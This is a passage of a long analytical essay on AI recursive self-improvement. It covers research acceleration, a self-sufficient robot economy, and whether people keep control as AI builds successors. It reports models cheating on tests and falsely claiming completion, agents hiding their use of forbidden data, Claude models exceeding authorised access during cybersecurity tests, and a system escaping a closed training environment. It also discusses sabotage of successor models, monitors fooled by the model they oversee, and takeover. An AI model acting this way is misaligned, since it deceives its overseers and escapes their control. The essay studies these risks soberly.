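Cunningham and colleagues admit that the calibration is very rough, and they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. The fourfold figure also covers only the work that people do, and an engineer who works four times as fast still has to wait for experiments.

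However, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity had risen from twice to four times its old level over the last four points alone, each of those points would have raised it by 19 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

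METR's newer measurement of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic does not contradict the calibration, because outside inputs were still growing, and over one year a single step up in speed would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration. The size of the step is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, so the 9 percent figure may already be out of date.

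### How fast algorithms improve

The calibration depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5 times a year for pretraining small models to 10 times a year for the entire process of building a frontier model.

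If efficiency actually improves by a factor of 10 a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 percent per point to about 7. The estimated 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency improves by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the threshold rises to about 18 percent.

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means each unit of effort has achieved less, which pushes the threshold back up. If efficiency and effort both grew tenfold a year, the threshold would be 15 percent again. Nobody outside the companies knows which combination of growth rates is right, so the finding that AI is below the threshold deserves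 little confidence.

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for computing power, and companies keep their computing figures secret. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer released some of these figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

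Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train models will attribute to it progress that came from better algorithms. Kaplan's figures are therefore a reason to raise estimates of recent algorithmic progress, and they weaken the argument that the loop would stall without ever-larger training runs. The loop may still need more chips, because a training run is only a small part of the computing that goes into a model, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

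Past gains may also not continue on a fixed stock of chips, because many algorithms help only when a company has enough computing power to exploit them. Davidson illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a neural network for each piece of text. In his invented numbers, it makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Companies were scaling up their training runs while they made these discoveries, so some of the measured gain came from the scaling.

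Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year earlier. In another invented example, an efficiency gain of about 3 times falls to 2.5 times when computing power stays the same. Real figures could be better or worse, and he asks AI companies to publish them. Researchers with rapidly growing computing budgets have also had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed budget. An AI that had to improve itself on the chips it already had might find such algorithms.

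### Different measures of progress

Whether AI progress is accelerating also depends on what people measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8.

Kaplan replied with cases in which a model's loss did not predict its ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, as IT之家 reported, but they scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The loss did not reflect one of the largest recent gains in AI, which came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

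Even a good measure can mislead if the scale is arbitrary. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a program beating a given opponent have risen exponentially. Fitting the growth equation to Elo ratings gives an r of 0, while fitting it to the odds gives 1. Ord shows that a true singularity would still be a singularity on a logarithmic scale, because when a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

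Some measures, though, could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of computer task METR uses. An AI could achieve that and still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas.

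### What could hold the loop back

More AI labour may not help if research is short of another input, such as chips for running experiments. How much a shortage matters depends on how easily labour can replace the missing input. If clever AI researchers can manage with fewer experiments, a shortage of chips merely slows them down. But if every new idea needs its own large experiment, a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting to use them.

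Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of its products, and the rest went on experiments. AI researchers would also need chips to run on, so they would compete with their own experiments for computing power. How well labour can replace experiments is perhaps the most important unknown in the debate. Two economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve, though this would be expensive.

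Research judgement still comes mostly from people, and spending more on AI models does not yet add much of it. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each percent of improvement. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, and beyond that point people achieved more for the same money. On this evidence, a company can't make the loop much stronger by spending more on its current models and needs better ones. However, the test had only one task, and volunteers had already made the easiest improvements.

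There is less agreement about data. Some researchers argue that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Improvements such as filtering bad text out of the pretraining data probably work only once. Companies also build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help make many more of these, which would let the supply of data grow along with the loop. Ord warns that performance may plateau where answers are hard to score, even with unlimited computing power.

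### Growth spurts

The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 10 times cheaper, training becomes 1.8 times cheaper. If it makes the process 100 times cheaper, training becomes only 1.98 times cheaper, and no further improvement to that process can cut the total cost by more than half. Progress would accelerate at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

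A spurt would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion while it is happening. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several growth curves on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks more like the effect of a new method than of AI improving itself. If AI gets good at finding new methods, one spurt could lead straight into the next, but otherwise progress will fall back to its old rate after each discovery.

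### Feedback through the economy

Revenue from more capable AI could relieve several of these shortages by paying for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops need to contribute only another 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself.

The feedback loop is already operating at the scale of single companies. AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year. But outside investment pays for most of their spending, so for now the loop depends largely on investors' expectations. It could weaken quickly if those expectations changed, even while the technology kept improving.

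Part of the recent growth may be impossible to repeat because it drew on reserves that the industry can use up only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, and it attributes the speed of the boom to existing resources. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had already moved onto computers.

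After that, AI companies would need new factories and power stations, and their spending could not keep growing faster than the economy indefinitely. For that spending to keep growing as fast, AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster, perhaps through robots that build the factories. Any of this would probably take years, whereas some software improvements take weeks. If a sudden acceleration comes in the next year or two, it will have to happen mostly on chips that already exist or are on order.

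## When machines could keep running without people

AI still needs people to power and cool its chips and to replace the ones that fail, however good its software becomes. People make new chips by mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and printing circuits on the wafers with lithography machines. Other people build those machines and the power stations that run them.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a threshold at which AI would no longer depend on this labour. She calls it a self-sufficient AI population, which includes the AI systems and the mines, factories, power plants and robots that support them. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead". An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would last only until the power failed or its chips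 wore out. According to The Sociable, a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND also lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction.

Machines are nowhere near this threshold today. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Tractors have made farms far more productive, but they would sit idle without people. The newsletter uses "adequacy" for the stage at which machines can just about produce something in a sector by themselves. Self-sufficiency requires more, because a robot population that builds nine robots for every ten that break will slowly shrink until none are left.

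### Robots that build robots

Capable robots could mine ore, make motors and assemble more robots, which would join the work. They could also build the factories and power stations that the additional robots would need. Today a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it. If factories could produce their own workers, the main limit on growth would be how fast the whole system could copy itself.

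Suppose one million robots can build another million in a year, along with everything the new robots need to do the same. At that rate, there would be 32 million robots after five years and 1.02 billion after ten, with 512 million of them built in the final year. If each doubling took two years, there would be only 32 million after ten years.

The number of robots is actually growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before. At that rate, one million robots would become 2.4 million in a decade.

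The best-known account of how growth could speed up is *The Industrial Explosion* by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), from the research group Forethought. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and factories could together copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. Eventually, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks.

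The last of these estimates is the most speculative, and it relies on biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours and that one bacterium reportedly doubles in under ten minutes. Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's paper objected that engineers might beat these speeds, since evolution doesn't always find the fastest design. These organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could build an industry that way, since they don't have to make computer chips. Genewein and colleagues caution that even superintelligence might be unable to reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

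### How fast an automated economy could grow

The one-year figure has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder combined these with data on each industry's buildings and equipment to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of each, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

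If robots and computers replaced workers and there were no new technology, output would double about every 15 months with factories keeping their present hours, or every 10 or 11 months with factories running around the clock. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which sets out the method, calculates that the 15 months would lengthen to just over two years if robots and computing were ten times as expensive. The price of robots has so little effect because they are cheap compared with the value of their work. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would pay for itself in six weeks.

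Today's economy couldn't start growing at that speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. If new equipment takes half a year to enter use and half of all output goes into investment, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. In a faster version, with no delays and factories running day and night, there are hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year. A billion robots in ten years is therefore not absurd, but the ten years would begin only once machines could do all the work.

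Many economists expect far less. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", meaning tasks that other tasks cannot easily replace. Even when machines do most tasks and improve quickly, human labour improves slowly and limits total output. In their model, AI-driven acceleration raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. The paper is very preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds, and they call this estimate the key weak link in their results.

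Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer about growth, provided the freed workers can learn those tasks. But even an economy 20 times the size of today's would not be self-sufficient, because it would stop if the people doing those tasks disappeared.

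Much of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which people still do some of the work, while Binder begins with one in which they do none. Part 1 acknowledges this, describing the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen.

### What slows the loop

Gears would run short first. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, that the world's entire current output of these gears would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. One million humanoids could not double in a year on that supply, and the tenth year of the example would need about a thousand times as many gears as the world makes now.

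Suppliers of reducers can expand, since these parts are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. In that case, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. These figures assume that people do the building, so capable robots could shorten the later stages.

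Delays cost more as growth gets faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* shows this with a simple economy that has one industry and reinvests everything. If a is the growth rate without delays and τ is the time in years before new equipment starts working, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g = a e^(−gτ)

When a is 0.8, output doubles every 10 months with no delay, every 17 months with a one-year delay and every 22 months with a two-year delay. More efficient production methods might cut the doubling time of a real automated economy to between four and eight months, but that estimate assumes that regulation takes no time and that construction is as fast as anyone has demonstrated. Concrete would still take time to harden, and a new chip plant would still take time to get most of its chips working.

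Metals look like a minor obstacle. As the best deposits ran out, mining a tonne of copper or nickel might take two to three times as much equipment, but mining is such a small part of the economy that growth would hardly slow. Oil is scarcer, and Part 1 estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so industrial growth could kill people without anyone intending it. An economy that ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

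Chips could be a harder limit. Readers of Part 1 argued that producers might be unable to double output of the most advanced chips every year, however much anyone spent. Binder doubts this because chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admits he has not investigated the question in detail. An input that makes up a small share of the cost can still limit all production if nothing can replace it, so the treatment of chips seems to be the weakest part of the estimate.

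Governments could also refuse to allow an automated economy. Binder thinks this would only delay one, since it could be built almost anywhere and the first country to allow it would become vastly richer. That conclusion may be hasty, because a permissive country would still need advanced chips and machine tools from the few places that make them, and those places could refuse to sell.

### What robots can do in 2026

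Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives a total of more than 22,000, from Counterpoint Research. But Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

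By Smart Analytics Global's count, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, doubling about every six months. The firm expects 60,000 this year and half a million by 2030, which implies that growth will slow to a doubling about every 16 months. Fast early growth from a small base is weak evidence about later growth, especially when it is unclear what the robots are for. Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70 percent of shipments in industrial and commercial uses, but Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids could do little useful work and that customers mainly bought them for research or marketing.

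The most capable robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and humanoids work on trial factory lines in China. These tasks are much easier than repairing a turbine or rewiring a substation, and people disagree about whether hardware or software is holding the robots back.

Binder blames software for robots' limits. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that no robot hand matches the touch and precision of a human one. He is more persuasive about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless to most businesses. If robots lasted only a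 year, a million of them would have to build a million replacements a year just to keep their numbers steady.

### How close the threshold is

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

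Lee's main reason is that the last 1 percent of the work is spread across the whole world. A robot might do nearly everything at a mine in Chile, but a person has to be there to do the rest, and the same is true of every other mine, port and telephone pole. Much of the necessary knowledge also isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

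Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on those jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The profit motive is strong in chip factories, which can't keep up with demand, but weaker for the thousands of obscure companies that supply them. Rapid progress in AI since the debate supports Cotra on intelligence, but is little evidence about robot motors and hands. Cotra would like someone to map which steps of the supply chain still need people, but nobody has yet, so both forecasts are largely guesses.

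### What the threshold means for the two outcomes

Below the threshold, no AI could outlive humanity for long. This would deter an AI from killing everyone only if it wanted to survive and judged its position correctly. It would not prevent a takeover either. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold power while people still did essential physical work. If the number of people they needed fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

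A small post-labour society would depend on many of the same machines. Its members could do some of the work themselves, and they wouldn't need the robot population to keep growing. But they would want farms, medicines and hospitals, which an AI could do without. They also couldn't shrink the workforce in proportion to their own numbers, because a chip plant needs its specialists whether it serves ten million customers or eight billion. If the owners lost their workers before machines could replace them, they would lose most of their comforts.

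Before machines can keep running without people, demand for human labour might even rise for a while, since Binder expects factories to hire more people during the rush to build robots. After that point, Binder thinks an automated economy could, within about a decade, produce enough to give everyone alive the living standard of a wealthy American, which would take more than ten times today's physical output.

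## Whether anyone stays in control as AI builds its successors

Even if machines could support everyone, they could end up supporting no one. Who lives depends on the aims of whichever people keep control of AI, or on the AI's own aims if people lose control.

Control means people can understand what an AI system is doing, correct it and switch it off. It differs from alignment, which means the system pursues the aims its developers intended. People could lose control of a well-aligned system without coming to harm, or keep control of a misaligned one for years. But the less control people have, the more their safety depends on the system being aligned.

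People could also lose control while still formally in charge. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers a loop in which AI does all the work and people only approve each step. They might stop understanding what they approve but keep approving it because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people would find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI's judgement of an even more capable one.

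### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. For illustration, if each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on its aims intact, those aims would have an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of surviving 20 generations. At 95 percent per generation, the chance would fall to 36 percent. For the aims to have a 90 percent chance of surviving 20 generations, each handover would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

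This assumes that the handovers succeed or fail independently, which is probably wrong. If one training method works on every model or on none, and the first handover has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed could also be 99 percent. But more capable models may be harder to align, which would make later handovers riskier.

The calculation also assumes nobody repairs flaws. Suppose each handover has a 5 percent chance of introducing a flaw, but people or later models fix flaws half the time. The chance that any generation is sound then settles at about 91 percent instead of falling towards zero. A series of imperfect handovers could therefore stay fairly safe for a long time, provided somebody can still find the flaws and no flawed generation does irreversible damage before it is fixed.

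Sabotage could prevent the repairs. Ord warns that RSI could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. Like human developers, the saboteur would have to solve the technical problem of making a more capable system share its aims. If it couldn't, then like Good's selfish machine, it might not want to build a successor. That difficulty offers some protection, but only until AI systems become good at alignment.

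### Less time and larger steps

Faster research leaves less time for testing. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the development of AI abilities more than it speeds up safety research, discussion within companies or society's ability to respond. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). People can't follow that many agents one by one, so they already depend on automated monitoring.

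Faster research also makes each new model a bigger step. If a company releases a model every six months and AI makes its research ten times faster, each release contains five years of progress at the old rate. To keep the steps as small as before, the company would have to release a model every 18 days, which would leave almost no time to test it. Ord worries that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. Larger steps would also widen the gap between the leading company and one a few months behind, so a single company's mistakes would matter more.

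How much control people could keep depends on the kind of AI that self-improvement produces. Conitzer took part in a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense, and its members' proposals ranged from better cybersecurity to stopping AI from sending out space probes. He thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that mostly stays on computers, and others an AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can understand. A third possibility is an AI whose concepts people can't understand. Asking people to guide it might be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help with the weakest of these systems, but probably not with the strongest.

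### Mistakes that nobody notices

Control could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a common plan for making superintelligence safe, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each generation helps produce the evidence that the next one is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the evidence is good enough, the company puts the new model to work, and that model helps assess the one after it. The danger is that the evidence could convince the company and still be wrong.

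Researchers cannot measure the alignment of a very capable AI directly, because that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm and seeing what it did. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal. Scientists often get such judgments wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. That mistake did little harm, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the error.

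Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AIs doing research may be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training an AI to win human approval leaves it with the errors that people don't notice. Some errors may be unlike any a person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Current models also misreport their work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many of these errors quite easily, but that may change as the work gets harder to check.

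Even sound studies can add up to a bad assessment if they share a weakness. Suppose each of ten studies would miss a scheming model half the time. All ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases if they fail independently, but could miss it in half of cases if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. AIs that do this research are especially likely to share assumptions if they have the same weights and training data. The 99 percent in the earlier calculation would come from an assessment like this, so the true figure could be much lower without anyone realising.

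### Whether AI could make its successors safer

Better AI may also be better at safety research. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave teams of Claude agents ten known faults to fix in small AI models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. They could see their scores on several safety tests but not the questions, and the researchers kept one more test secret.

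The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also worked on the secret tests, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one fault, and together they covered seven. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

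The comparison favoured the agents because they could try again after each result, while the humans could not. Their score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and regard the result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine. They found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden data, and excluded those runs. When the agents tried to improve results on a single safety test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

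People had chosen the faults and the tests, and Bowkis and colleagues consider that part the hardest to automate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is optimistic about this kind of research because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less sure about other kinds. A reader of the essay commented that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, since its results are easier to measure and a company can recover from failure and try again. Chen and colleagues have shown that AI can fix faults people know how to measure, but the greater danger probably comes from faults nobody has thought to measure.

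Handing all alignment research to AI would be a much bigger step. Conitzer considers fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be people's last piece of alignment work. If people took no further part, safety would depend on whether that first system was aligned. This is a strong argument against leaving AI to do the research unsupervised, but a weaker one against using AI heavily while people check the results. Anthropic can also imagine models aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they found none. But people would have to judge whether a model was that trustworthy before relying on it.

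### What current models have shown

Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models misaligned in two ways: they pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour and no aim beyond the assigned task.

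This is quite different from an AI seeking power, but Anthropic had not learned from tests before release how serious the problem was. Afterwards, it tried new automated monitors on the records of the incidents. One type would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An AI overseer can therefore adopt the mistake of the AI it oversees, much as Bowkis and colleagues feared. In simulated reruns, newer Claude models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates that concern the company. This suggests that developers can fix some flaws between generations, but people led these fixes and had months to make them.

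OpenAI paused its most advanced training in late September 2026 after a system in a supposedly closed training environment reached the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on October 1 without live internet access. The company had also set AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments, and they found some in almost every service that gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had lost control of one system's internet access, but it could still stop the training and use AI to find other weaknesses.

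Researchers could rely less on an AI's behaviour if they could read its internal workings, which is the aim of a field called interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how methods that had succeeded on very simple models failed on real ones in 2024 and 2025. On practical tasks, such as detecting when an AI is lying, the methods generally did no better than simpler techniques. Researchers gave up hope of one technique that would explain everything, but interest in the field has since revived.

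None of this is a method for controlling superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. People can mostly still detect and correct misalignment in current models, but their methods depend on the models being weak enough to catch.

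### Slowing or stopping the loop

People can interrupt the loop for as long as they control the computers it runs on. A pause doesn't have to stop all research equally. When OpenAI suspended much of its work in August until it met stricter security rules, it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. Putting safety research first helps with Ord's concern about it falling behind, though it may be hard to separate from other research because a better training method can serve both.

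Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model with significantly greater abilities can help improve future models, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic will first try a 14-day wait that exempts safety and security work.

The length of the wait matters a great deal if the loop becomes fast. Even if development took no time, 20 generations would need more than three years with 60-day waits, but only nine months with 14-day waits. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time per generation, which by Ord's reasoning rules out a singularity. But older models could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might make many small improvements that each fall short of "significantly greater" without triggering a wait. The wait is also useful only if researchers know what to look for.

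Competition makes long pauses difficult. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. When OpenAI announced its earlier pause in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. A critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* objects that Anthropic's current safety policy drops its earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

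Conitzer uses a simple game to work out when rivals would hold back. Two developers each decide whether to start a loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer who starts one gains a benefit of 1, and each loop does the same expected damage to both developers. The table shows the results for three levels of damage.

| Expected damage from one loop | If two loops do twice the damage | If two loops do no more damage than one |
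|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

When damage is 3/4 and adds up, the developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. An agreement to hold back would need inspections and penalties, because each side would gain by breaking it.

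In the case at the bottom right, if one developer has already started, the damage will happen anyway, so the other may as well collect the benefit. If neither has started, neither wants to. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each might light candles only because the other already does, though neither would if they lived there alone. Each developer would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

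The problem is harder when developers disagree about the danger. One that puts the damage at 1/4 will start in either version of the game, however worried its rival is. Checking on rivals is also difficult because, as Anthropic notes, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic adds that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built such systems for weapons, but it took them decades.

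### Whether a wealthy few would be spared

If people lost control of AI, wealth would probably not protect anyone. Owners contribute money, decisions and connections, but superintelligent machines would not need owners for any of these. Ownership is a legal right, which helps only while somebody enforces it. If misaligned machines controlled enforcement, a billionaire would have no stronger claim to a data centre than anyone else.

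In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He assumes that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment, and asks what superintelligent firms would do in a market with almost no political limits. Firms grow by reinvesting what remains after they pay wages and taxes, replace worn-out equipment and pay their owners. Those that pay their owners nothing have more to reinvest, so they should outgrow the rest. Machines would replace senior managers and investors too, until firms had no effective owners or belonged only to other firms. The economy would then grow without benefiting anyone, including the people who used to be rich.

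The first argument fails if developers align the machines to a few owners, because greater ability does not change a machine's aims. An AI could surpass its owner at everything and still work for that owner. Pueyo's version is harder to dismiss because he assumes that alignment succeeds. But it holds only if firms compete for a long time under rules that nobody changes, and owners with obedient superintelligence could ban ownerless firms, buy them or agree not to compete.

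Firms that paid their owners only a little would also fall behind their competitors slowly. Suppose one firm reinvests all its earnings and doubles in size every year, while an otherwise identical firm pays 1 percent of its earnings to its owners. After ten years, the second firm would be only 7 percent smaller. It would take a century to fall to half the size of the first, and firms growing that fast would run out of energy and materials long before then. Pueyo's argument is stronger if firms fight over scarce resources instead of just growing at different speeds, because a small disadvantage could then be fatal.

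Owners would still have to keep the machines following their instructions through every generation. The 36 percent chance over 20 generations applies to both a billionaire's instructions and a democratic government's. Pueyo sees some hope in this because it gives the rich and powerful their own reason to support change. It should at least make them want alignment to work before the loop runs freely. But an owner who cared only about personal safety would be satisfied with machines that obeyed one person, and everyone else would depend on what that person wanted.

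## How many people a misaligned AI would kill

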